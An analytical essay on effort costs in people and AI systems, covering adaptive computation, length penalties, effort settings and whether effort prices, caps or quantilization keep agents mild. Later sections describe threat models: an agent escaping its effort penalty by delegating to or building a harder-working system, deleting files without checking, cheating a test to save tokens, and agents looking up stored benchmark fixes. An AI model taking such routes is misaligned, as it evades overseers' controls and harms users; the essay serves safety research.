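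The argument also works if a person has only one open-ended want. Someone may be content with their house, job and income, but if they want to prevent as much suffering as possible, there will always be more to do.

The argument is a convincing warning that we can't infer small wants from small actions, but it is less convincing as evidence that effort is what restrains people, because the genie removes several restraints at once. A person who makes the wish doesn't have to work, pay for it, risk failure, break any law or fear an unforeseen disaster. Any of these might have been the main obstacle.

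Wanting to end malaria is also less extreme than wanting to cover galaxies with pink cars. Ending malaria would be a large change, but it has a natural stopping point and most people would approve of it. Someone could make the wish and then go back to watching television. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the genie would still be there the next day, and that curing cancer would be an obvious second wish. But they describe conversations in which they try to persuade people, and they don't report how many people agree or how many wishes those people would make.

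Most people in the lottery survey turned down an effortless $100 billion, which seems to suggest that the cost of effort doesn't explain their moderation. But the survey was about what people need for their own ideal life, while the genie's wish benefits others. Someone could sincerely answer $10 million in the survey and still say yes to the genie.

### Laziness or contentment

Limited wants and a dislike of effort can also work together. Someone with limited wants could still keep checking and securing what they have, like the machine that paints more cars to be surer that one is pink. Suppose more work would raise a person's certainty of having what they want from 99.9% to 99.99%. The gain is 0.0009 of what the want is worth, so even a slight dislike of effort will make them stop. If their wants were unlimited, there would always be a larger prize to pursue, and the same dislike would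 not stop them for long.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by raising the stakes while keeping the work the same. If the students in Caplin and colleagues' experiment could win 100 times as much, those who had stopped because of effort should search much longer, while those with only a modest use for money should change their search less. The prizes would have to be large enough to matter to the students' lives, so the experiment would be expensive.

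Researchers could also test this explanation by changing a person's cost of effort. Methylphenidate makes some people more willing to do a hard N-back task, and researchers could check whether it also makes them want more from life. If people on the drug took on harder tasks but kept the same goals, the cost of effort would explain how hard they work better than it explains how much they want.

The genie question would also be more informative if researchers changed one thing at a time. They could ask a representative sample about a wish that takes a year of hard work but has no risk, one that takes no work but might go wrong, and one that takes no work but would anger the neighbours. They could also compare wishes for oneself with wishes for others. If people refused mainly when the wish took work, that would support the effort explanation. If most people would accept an effortless wish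 to end malaria but turn down an effortless $100 billion, their moderation would come largely from how little they want for themselves, and we could not count on it to limit what they would do for a cause.

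## How effort is priced and capped in current AI models

Researchers have to infer a person's effort cost from the person's choices, which is partly why they can't yet say how much of human moderation it explains. AI developers can set this cost themselves during training. They have used effort prices and caps for at least ten years, mainly to save computing time and money.

### Teaching a network when to stop

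A neural network turns an input into an answer through layers of simple calculations. An ordinary network does as much work on an easy input as on a hard one of the same size. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a way to vary the amount of work.

The network can process the same input several times. After each pass, a part of the network called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the total reaches 1.2 on the third pass, so the network stops there. Its output is a weighted average of the results of the three passes, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The last weight is 0.2 instead of 0.4 so that the weights add up to 1.

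Graves defined the ponder cost as the number of passes plus this last weight, which makes 3.2 in the example. The number of passes changes only in jumps, so a training method that works by small adjustments can't reduce it directly. The last weight changes smoothly. The training procedure then minimises:

total loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

Here τ is an effort price. Without it, a network would tend to use as many passes as it could, because extra passes help it avoid errors. Graves also capped effort, usually at 100 passes per input. Trained networks used far fewer, so the cap mattered mainly early in training, before the halting unit worked properly.

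In one test, the networks received 64 numbers at once, each 1, −1 or 0, and had to work out whether the number of 1s was odd. Without extra passes they were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or lower, the average error fell below 5%. The results depended heavily on τ, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose it unless computing time and errors could be put in the same unit, such as money. Psychologists have a similar problem, since none of their methods has a unit of effort.

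Graves also tried penalizing networks for the expected number of passes, but they learned to "cheat" by making many passes while keeping the expected number low. For example, a network could give the first pass a weight of 0.98 and the tenth pass the remaining 0.02. The expected number of passes would be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or about 1.2, although the network had made ten. It could still use the result of the tenth pass by making the numbers from that pass large enough to dominate the weighted average.

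### A default amount of thinking

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the weighted average with a random decision to stop. After pass n, the halting unit gives λₙ, the chance of stopping now if the network has not stopped already. The overall chance of stopping at pass n is:

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

If the first three values of λ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the network stops after one pass 20% of the time, after two passes 40% of the time and after three passes 36% of the time. It goes on to a fourth pass 4% of the time. The training procedure minimises:

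total loss = Σ pₙ × error at pass n + β × D(p‖default)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Zénon and colleagues also used to measure the effort of overriding a habit. Here it measures how far the network's stopping times differ from a default pattern set by the designer, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Unlike Graves's penalty, this one can also discourage a network from stopping too early.

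The default was fairly loose. When Banino and colleagues set it to an average of ten passes, the networks settled at about three. Only a default of roughly one pass kept them from solving the odd-or-even problem. In a harder version, the researchers trained networks on inputs with up to 48 relevant numbers and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and used about five passes, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet needed 1,658 steps, while a similar network using Graves's method needed 10,161.

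PonderNet has been less reliable in later tests. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained networks to add binary numbers, then tested them on problems unlike those in training. A PonderNet-style rule often ended up stopping at nearly the same pass every time, and its results varied a lot between runs. A stopping rule trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that earn a reward, was more accurate and more stable.

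### Length penalties

Reasoning models are language models that generate a stretch of working, often a long one, before they answer. Each reasoning token takes roughly the same amount of computing, so the number of tokens plays the part that the number of passes played for Graves. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. If the reward depends only on being correct, nothing discourages long working, so developers often add a length penalty. In its simplest form:

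reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus c × number of tokens

Suppose a hard problem has the chances of success shown below. The last two columns give the average reward for two values of c.

| Tokens used | Chance of a correct answer | Reward if 1,000 tokens cost 0.02 | Reward if 1,000 tokens cost 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.60 | −0.20 |

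Training favours 10,000 tokens with the lower penalty per token and 2,000 with the higher one. For an easy problem that the model gets right 98% of the time with 500 tokens and 99% with 2,000, training favours 500 tokens with either penalty. A single penalty can therefore teach a model to write more on hard problems, if it can recognise them.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises several ways developers control how much effort models use. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a penalty per token and a continuous effort value, so one model learned a range of behaviours. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 trained specialist models with different length penalties, then taught a single model to imitate them. Kimi K3's training penalises attempts only when they exceed a token budget set for each problem. Qwen3's developers use a plain effort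 cap, which interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out.

A length penalty applies only during training. When someone later asks the model a question, it receives no reward to weigh against the tokens it uses, so it follows the habits it learned in training, like a player in the ticket game who practised under one fee and kept the same stopping rule after the fee was removed.

### The settings that users choose

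Most developers now let users adjust the effort. These are the settings that Sun and colleagues tested:

| Model | Effort settings tested |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna versions) and Claude Sonnet 5 | none, low, medium, high, extra high |
| Inkling | none, low, medium, high, max |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | none, low, high, max |
| GLM-5.2 | none, high, max |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max |

The first four models also have a max setting, which Sun and colleagues left out because it was too expensive to test. The setting names don't mean the same amount of work across developers, who publish only some of the details.

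Some developers have also let users set a token budget directly. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026), a consultancy's guide, lists such budgets for Google's Gemini 2.5 and older Claude models, and reports that Anthropic is replacing its version with an effort setting. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as tokens in the visible answer.

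The effort setting can greatly change the cost of using a model. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that, in a simple choice task, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort as at minimal.

Users and researchers also cap effort from outside the model. In their software-repair tests, Sun and colleagues stopped an agent after 250 calls to the model or $5 of spending. A separate program enforces such a cap, so it works even if the model has no tendency to limit its own effort.

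### Reasoning tokens and human thinking time

If a model writes more tokens on problems people find hard, counting tokens might be a way to measure its effort. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, tested this by comparing the length of a model's reasoning with the time people take to respond. Evelina Fedorenko, a brain scientist at MIT, led the work, according to MIT News.

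The final study covered seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and intuitive judgment. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between the number of tokens and people's response times averaged 0.57 within a task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89. Between task averages, the correlation was 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on seven points and averaging removes the variation between individual problems.

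A long question takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more, so response times and model output could correlate without any similarity in thinking. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between an item's length and people's response times, so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. The relationship between people and models remained highly significant for at least one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

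Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that de Varda and colleagues assumed the correlations reflected a causal link. They changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long reasoning for questions as trivial as 2 + 2, and suggested that the model had learned to be wordy. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity is in how much thinking problems require, and doesn't imply that people and models think the same way.

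The link between people's response times and models' reasoning tokens also fails in some tasks. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested it with invented Italian words. In one experiment, people chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word. In the other, they chose which of two real words was closer to an invented one. The researchers compared the response times with the reasoning tokens of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, using two versions of the instructions. Only one of the eight correlations was reliable (0.28, p = .046), and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if there were no relationship. Each correlation used only 50 items, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. People also make these choices by intuition, which may not take longer for the same reasons as working through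 a sum.

Even a strong correlation would show only that people and models spend longer on the same problems. In people, time and effort are different things. For example, some players in Kool and colleagues' experiments accepted a longer game to avoid switching rules. Time is a better guide to a model's effort, since each token takes about the same computing, but the number of tokens still doesn't measure how useful the thinking was.

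The length of a model's reasoning also can't show whether the model stops for the reasons people do. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that people and models both spent longer on harder problems, so the usual correlation made them look alike. When Wang held the problem fixed, they differed in how they decided to stop, with people tending to disengage and models tending to keep going. Wang concludes that reasoning length reflects a problem's difficulty but misses this control over stopping. The children whose pupils narrowed when a string of digits grew too long are an example of disengaging.

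Models also divide their effort badly between problems. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they write too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones. On trivial questions, a reasoning model can write tens or hundreds of times more than a model without reasoning, with hardly any gain in accuracy. Some models keep reasoning after the user tells them to answer directly, or set aside a correct answer the user supplied and start thinking again.

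### A setting that changed very little

Hu and Wang asked whether a model's effort setting affects how closely its reasoning resembles a person's. They considered three possibilities. The resemblance might increase with effort, it might peak at medium effort because low effort leads to too little thinking and high effort to too much, or it might stay the same.

They gave two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six tasks at low, medium and high effort. Most of the items and the human response times came from de Varda and colleagues' set of tasks:

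| Task | Items | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | 84 | 60 (both arithmetic tasks) |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Working out relations, such as who is taller | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgments about causes | 144 | 58 |

The number of tokens correlated with people's response times in every task at every setting, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.89 at all three settings. Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder sums, such as those with and without carrying a digit, and the models used more tokens on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down reliably when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. Wordiness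 alone probably would not produce such a close match with people.

Hu and Wang conclude that the models' match with people comes from training and that the effort setting doesn't affect it. But the setting also had little effect on how much the models reasoned. In arithmetic, they used almost exactly the same number of tokens at high effort as at low effort. In tasks with longer reasoning, the difference was larger but still modest. Hu and Wang point out that an unchanged match is uninformative if the setting fails to change the amount of reasoning. For arithmetic at least, their three measurements were of nearly the same behavior.

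Their statistical test was also inconclusive, because the data were only a little over twice as likely if the setting had no effect on the match as if it had one. They tested only two models from one family, and they recommend repeating the study with larger changes in the budget.

Hu and Wang interpret the setting as an upper limit on how much the model can write, while training determines how much it actually writes. This fits the arithmetic results, because raising a limit changes nothing for a model that would already stop well below it. Under this interpretation, the setting would be an effort cap in the sense used for machines.

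A separate study of smaller models that learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning helps their case that training sets the amount. The larger model's token counts had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's response times. The smaller models still wrote long reasoning, but their correlation was only 0.34.

### High effort on easy tasks

Sun and colleagues came to a different view of the setting after testing the eight models in the table above. They used 30 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, and 44 software repairs. The computer tasks and software repairs are long jobs in which the agent repeatedly acts and looks at the result.

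Higher effort usually helped. GPT-5.6-luna got 25% of its attempts at the maths problems right with reasoning switched off, 76% at low effort and 97% at extra high effort. To find out whether the extra effort was necessary, Sun and colleagues looked only at the tasks a model had solved at every setting. Low effort was enough for these tasks, so a model that adjusted its effort to the difficulty would have spent about the same on them at every setting.

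Instead, costs rose steeply with the effort setting. On the command-line tasks, extra high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The largest increase for any model and set of tasks was 42 times. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting works more like a multiplier than an upper limit.

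For a task that needs 1,000 tokens, raising an upper limit from 5,000 to 20,000 doesn't change how many tokens the model uses, while raising a multiplier from 1 to 4 increases its use to 4,000. Both studies may be right about what they tested. Hu and Wang used two GPT-OSS models on short questions, while Sun and colleagues tested other models, partly on long jobs, and developers build the effort setting in different ways.

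Part of the extra cost comes from rereading, because an agent sends the whole history of the job each time it calls the model, and the user pays for the model to read it. If every call adds the same amount to the history, twice as many calls means about four times as much reading. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls per repair at low effort and 28.4 at extra high effort, and its reading charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

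Switching reasoning off can therefore cost more than leaving it on low. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls on average without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Turning reasoning off saved the cost of thinking before each call, but the model made more calls, and each one incurred a charge for reading a growing history.

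At higher effort, the agents also checked their own work more, including on tasks they failed. In the original version of the software repair tasks, the project's records contained the correct fix, and GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the records and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent benefit of thinking harder came from finding the answer.

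Higher effort sometimes failed where lower effort had succeeded. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high effort on the command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. However, Sun and colleagues ran each of these long tasks only once per setting. In a follow-up with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as expected by chance. The evidence that high effort wastes money on easy tasks is much stronger than the evidence that it makes a model worse at them.

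Sun and colleagues also counted the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. This raised the cost of a software repair by GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort from $1.24 to $4.62. The waiting time is an opportunity cost, but it falls on the user and doesn't affect the model's behavior.

### How this differs from human effort

People decide how hard to try partly based on the current stakes, how long they have been working and what else they could be doing. For a model, the developer sets the length penalty in training and the user picks the effort setting, usually once for a whole job. Nobody has shown that a model feels anything like fatigue. The cost of each step rises during a long job as the history grows, but the user pays it, and nothing in the process discourages the model from continuing. People's aversion to effort may protect a scarce capacity or steer them toward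 something better, whereas developers use length penalties to save money and time.

In Lieder and colleagues' model of cognitive control, people learn from experience how much effort a kind of situation deserves. A length penalty teaches a language model something roughly similar. Both people and models can apply what they learned to a situation where it is wrong, which may be why models use so many tokens on trivial questions.

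### Whether models avoid effort

People choosing between an easy and a hard deck of cards tend to take the easy one. In the closest equivalent in Sun and colleagues' experiments, a model read a task description and picked its own effort level before starting. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if an outside check showed that the answer was wrong. On the command-line tasks, this rule raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate to 88.6%, from 83.0% when it always used its top setting, and cut the cost by 17%. But the rule needs a reliable check, which many users don't have.

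This test shows that models are poor at judging in advance how much effort a task needs. It doesn't show whether they dislike effort, because the aim was to match the setting to the task, and a model that picks low effort may have judged the task easy.

A test of avoidance would follow Kool and colleagues more closely. Researchers could offer a model two sources of problems with the same reward and chance of success, but make one source take far more tokens and let the model discover the difference over many rounds. A model that moved toward the source requiring fewer tokens would be behaving as people do. The researchers would have to avoid calling either source hard or easy, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text by people who prefer easy work, and those words might prompt it to reproduce that preference. They could then raise the reward for the longer problems until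 the model switched, as Westbrook and colleagues did with people, to see whether something like a trade-off between reward and effort was guiding its choices.

The behavior researchers have recorded so far doesn't look much like effort avoidance. Reasoning models keep going on problems where people give up, and they tend to answer at length even when told to be brief. Agents looked up the stored fixes most often at the highest effort setting, where they also used the most tokens, so they don't seem to have been saving effort, though people often take ready-made answers for that reason.

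## What an effort price or cap would do to an AI agent

Developers could use effort prices and caps to keep an agent from going to extremes, as well as to save money. Each account of human effort suggests a way to do this, and each would work badly under different conditions:

| Account of human effort | Design for an agent | When it restrains the agent least |
|---|---|---|
| A fuel that runs out | A budget that a separate program enforces | When the agent can get work done outside the budget |
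| Opportunity cost | A charge for shared computing | When machines are idle |
| Expected value of control | A fixed price per unit of thinking | When a lot is at stake |
| Information cost | A penalty for departing from default behavior | When the default is bad or a lot is at stake |

### Budgets and charges

Psychologists never found the mental fuel that was supposed to run out in people, but a designer can give an agent a limited budget of tokens or money. If the budget covers only thinking, the work can shift into extra steps, as happened when Sun and colleagues turned reasoning off. Users may also be unable to check a budget that the model's provider runs, because they can't see how much reasoning they are getting or whether it contributed to the result. And a fixed budget lets an agent do more as models improve, so a limit that keeps this year's agent modest may not restrain next year's.

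If the designer bases the price of thinking on what else the computers could be doing, the price follows demand. If other customers would pay $3 for an hour on a processor by day and 30 cents by night, the agent's thinking is ten times cheaper at night, when fewer people may be watching it. Software can also be copied, so the agent's thinking takes only hardware away from other work, and companies keep building more hardware.

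A fixed price per unit of thinking doesn't depend on how busy the machines are. A designer could instead make the price rise with every step and fall with rest, which is roughly how a build-up of waste would work in the brain. High stakes would then still increase the agent's effort, but by less than at a fixed price.

### A cap and a price in the ticket game

In Megan Kinniment's ticket game, a player who pays 0.02 for each ticket, worth a random amount between 0 and 1, does best to stop at the first one worth 0.8 or more. Kinniment didn't compare this price with a cap, so the comparison below extends her game and its numbers are not hers.

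Suppose another player pays nothing but can print only five tickets. The best of the five is worth 5/6 on average, or about 0.83, whatever the prizes are. Suppose also that tickets above 0.998 stand for extreme plans, the kind people worry a powerful agent would find.

| Prizes multiplied by | Average ticket, price of 0.02 | Average ticket, cap of 5 | Chance of an extreme ticket, price | Chance of an extreme ticket, cap |
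|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 100% | 1% |

At ordinary stakes, the price works better than the cap. Both players print about five tickets, but the one who pays can stop early after a lucky draw and continue after unlucky ones, so they end up with a better ticket. At high stakes, the price no longer restrains the player, but the cap still does.

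A designer could use both a price and a cap. With a price of 0.02 and a cap of 50 tickets, the cap would almost never matter at ordinary stakes. With prizes 10,000 times larger, the player would hit the cap most of the time and get an extreme ticket about 10% of the time.

Another remedy is to keep the stakes small. An agent that scores at most 1 for painting a car pink can't earn a larger reward, so even a small effort price would make it stop after a few checks. The GreaterWrong entry on mild optimization similarly recommends combining a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve, a penalty for side effects, and a way of pursuing both without going to extremes.

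Kinniment notes another possible benefit of a price. Once an agent solving a set of puzzles has checked its answers until it is confident, the price of more computing exceeds the gain. The agent then does best to compute as little as possible, which might include switching itself off. If the puzzles are hard enough or the price high enough, it might give up at once.

### What restraint costs in performance

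All this assumes that designers will accept a worse ticket. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses limiting how hard an agent optimizes, on the idea that finding a way to game the reward takes more search than finding the behavior the designers want. The paper concludes that the safety gain would not be worth restricting the agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan, by having training ignore outcomes beyond a certain horizon. The agent then has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes.

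*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence of how large the loss might be. It tested agents on improving the way AI systems are trained. At the lowest effort setting, 8.0% of submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, and the rest adjusted things like budgets and logging. At the highest setting, 64.0% changed the algorithm. The average score roughly doubled, from 0.094 to 0.196, while the median cost of exploring each task rose from $1.69 to $34.60.

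This result supports the hope that agents with limited effort will stick to modest plans. It also shows why a company might not want them to, since the gains came from the ambitious changes. The researchers did not test whether any of the changes were harmful, so the result shows how bold the agents were but doesn't tell us whether they were safe.

### Staying close to a default

Zénon and colleagues' account, in which effort is the information needed to override a habit, suggests penalizing an agent for departing from its default behavior. A related idea in AI alignment is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each action by default. P might describe what a sensible person would do, for example. The designer chooses a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction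 q, and picks among those at random:

Q(x) = P(x) ÷ q if action x is above the cutoff, and 0 if it is below

If there are 1,000 equally likely ways to paint a car and q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks one of the best hundred at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version that handles ties by dividing the remaining probability among the actions at the cutoff in proportion to P. For example, suppose q is 0.25 and there are ten equally likely actions, with one clear best and three tied for second. The best gets 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 40%, and the three tied actions get 20% each.

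A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was by default. If a person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would do it at most once in 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. Someone who picks at random will probably be fine, but someone who searches as hard as possible for the apple with the highest score may end up with the rotten one, if something about it raises its score.

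A price on information and quantilization both keep an agent near its default, but a large enough reward can outweigh the price, while quantilization caps the departure. Suppose again that each bit of departure subtracts one point, and that an action with a default chance of 1 in 10,000 has a reward 20 points higher than everything else. Under the price, the agent would choose that action about 99% of the time, because 20 points multiply its odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most 1 time in 1,000, whatever the reward, and would never depart from its default by more than log₂(1/q), or about 3.3 bits.

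In the ticket game, a price per ticket has the same effect as a quantilizer whose base distribution is the machine's tickets. A player who stops at the first ticket worth at least 0.8 ends up with one that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, as would a quantilizer with q at 0.2. When the top prize is 1, a price of c per ticket is equivalent to a q of √(2c). Multiplying the prizes by 100 at the same price cuts the equivalent q from 0.2 to 0.02, so a price acts like a quantilizer that becomes less cautious as the stakes rise.

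Quantilization has problems of its own:

- Someone has to supply a base distribution that is safe to sample from, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such distributions would come from.
- The protection weakens over a series of choices. Three choices with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it was by default.
- The GreaterWrong entry points out that a quantilizer might fall short when good long-run outcomes are very unlikely by default. An agent that is supposed to cure a disease has to do something people hardly ever do.

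### Getting another system to do the thinking

Suppose the player in the ticket game can pay a fee d to hand the search to someone who isn't charged for tickets. That person will keep printing until they have a ticket worth almost 1, so the player ends up with about 1 − d.

A player who searches alone ends up with 1 − √(2c) on average, after paying for the tickets. With c at 0.02, for example, the final ticket is worth 0.9 on average and the five tickets cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8. So the player should hand over the search whenever d is less than √(2c). This calculation also goes beyond Kinniment's.

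| Price per ticket (c) | Average number of tickets | Left after paying for tickets | Hands over the search if the fee is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.0002 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Raising the price from 0.02 to 0.08 halves how much the player searches but doubles the fee the player would pay to avoid searching. A higher price on an agent's own thinking makes delegation more attractive.

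Higher stakes also favor handing over the search, if the fee is a fixed sum. With prizes 100 times larger and tickets still at 0.02, the player would pay up to 2 to hand it over, compared with 0.2 before.

The incentive disappears if the charge applies to all the thinking the agent causes, because the player would then pay both the fee and the tickets. Kinniment thinks such a charge would be very hard to specify. It would have to cover the thinking of any system the agent hires or builds, but not all the thinking that people do in future as a result of the agent's actions. An agent charged for human thinking might avoid giving people anything to think about.

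### Whether a lazy agent would stay lazy

In *Can we just make it lazy?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable enough lazy AI would find a way to have its work done for it, like a person who hates work and sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do it all. Even an AI that didn't mind working might find it just as easy to build the other mind as to do the job. A lazy AI might also remove its own laziness if that took little effort.

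The GreaterWrong entry describes an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The plan "turn yourself into a maximizer" passes that test, so the agent would accept it. The agent would accept keeping its current way of deciding, but it would also accept switching to others. It is therefore not reflectively stable, meaning that it has no reason to stay the way it is. The entry also warns that small steps can have the same effect, because in many parts of an agent's thinking it is as easy to take the highest-ranked option as a random good one.

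Yudkowsky and Soares don't think training would solve this. They accept that developers could, at great expense, penalize an AI for doing too much on practice problems. But they predict the result would be "something like a surface patch" that would fail once developers pushed the AI to do something as hard as curing cancer. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler rule for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder." They also doubt that companies would try, since customers want agents that persist.

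Kinniment has two replies. The first is that an agent has to find an escape before it can use one, and a penalty on thinking makes it stop looking sooner. She calls such a penalty partly self-protecting, because even a badly designed one lowers the chance that the agent finds its flaws. As a made-up example, suppose one plan in 1,000 is an escape worth nearly 1, and the rest are ordinary plans with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that takes the first plan worth at least 0.8 will pick an escape about 0.5% of the time. The chance rises to about 5% with a threshold of 0.98 and about 33% with 0.998.

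These numbers hold only if the agent comes across plans at random and escapes are as rare as any other unusual idea. That may not be true of delegation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes tests in which several agents work on one task, so delegating part of a job is already normal for an agent. An agent that learned to delegate in training might consider it first.

Her second reply is that this kind of mildness might be reflectively stable by default, because the agent in her model is still a maximizer and would not gain by adopting a different way of deciding. This is an advantage over the agent that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success, but the stability only preserves whatever goal the agent has. If the goal penalizes only the agent's own thinking, a stable agent will consistently look for someone else to think for it. It will consistently refuse to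 build a harder-working system if the penalty also covers any system it builds. A satisficer is indifferent between these options, while Kinniment's agent has a strong preference, so its safety depends heavily on how well the designer wrote the penalty.

Kinniment concedes that the protection weakens over time. If the chance of an escape is the same at every step, an escape becomes almost certain over enough steps. At 0.1% per step, the chance of an escape within 1,000 steps is 63%. Keeping that below 1% would require a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per step. A cap helps in a way that a price can't, since an agent that stops after 100 steps has only about a 10% chance of escaping at 0.1% per step.

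She also expects that the change could be sudden. An agent that partly escapes the penalty thinks a little harder, which makes it more likely to find a way to escape the rest of it. A small change in the size of the penalty, or in what the agent thinks it could gain, might therefore turn a mild agent into a relentless one with little warning.

Nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction directly, because it concerns AIs far more capable than people. But part of the dispute is testable now. Researchers could charge an agent for its own reasoning, let it delegate to a second agent without charge, and vary the charge. If the agent delegates more as the charge rises, the incentive in the ticket game operates in practice. If trained agents ignore the charge, that would suggest their effort comes from habit rather than from weighing costs.

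### Harmful plans that take little thought

An agent can do damage without escaping, because a harmful plan may be the one that takes the least thinking. Similarly, a person can start a forest fire without a clever plan. The GreaterWrong entry raises the possibility that an agent that doesn't try hard could still find a solution that fills the galaxies with pink cars.

The problem is worse if the price covers the computing needed to carry out a plan as well as to choose it. Kinniment expects that designers would find it hard to separate the two, so a price meant to discourage searching would also favour short, simple plans. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. It can delete the largest folder with one command, or first run ten commands to check whether anyone needs it. A price on computing pushes the agent toward deleting the folder without checking.

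Anthropic treats this kind of corner-cutting as a safety problem. In one test for Claude Opus 4.8, researchers wrote small, deliberately misleading programs. A function might silently limit a number passed from elsewhere in the program, so the model had to trace through several files to work out the final value. Claude Opus 4.7 made a lazy guess and got the answer wrong 25% of the time, while Opus 4.8 always got it right.

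A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is closer to the disk example. The model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and confusing evidence makes a healthy machine look faulty. A model that investigates too little takes the machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem, but the test also rewards hesitation, since the right answer is always to leave the machine alone. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 beat the more advanced Mythos 5 because it was more reluctant to act, not because it was more thorough.

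In this test, reluctance to act made Opus 4.7 safer, but reluctance to think would have made it more dangerous. An effort price makes an agent reluctant to think unless the designer applies the price to actions and keeps it low for thinking.

### Cheating to save effort

A price on effort can also make cheating more attractive than honest work. In this invented example, a task pays 1 if the agent passes a test, and the agent can pass by doing the work or by fooling the test:

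| Plan | Tokens | Chance of passing | Reward if 1,000 tokens cost 0.005 | Reward if 1,000 tokens cost 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10,000 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Cheat that is easy to find | 1,000 | 90% | 0.895 | 0.88 |
| Cheat that is hard to find | 9,000 | 90% | 0.855 | 0.72 |

Raising the effort price makes the easy cheat the agent's best plan. A cap of 5,000 tokens would be worse because it would rule out the honest work. A higher price does discourage the hard cheat, the kind Taylor and colleagues had in mind when they suggested that gaming takes more search. The effect of limited effort therefore depends on which cheats are available.

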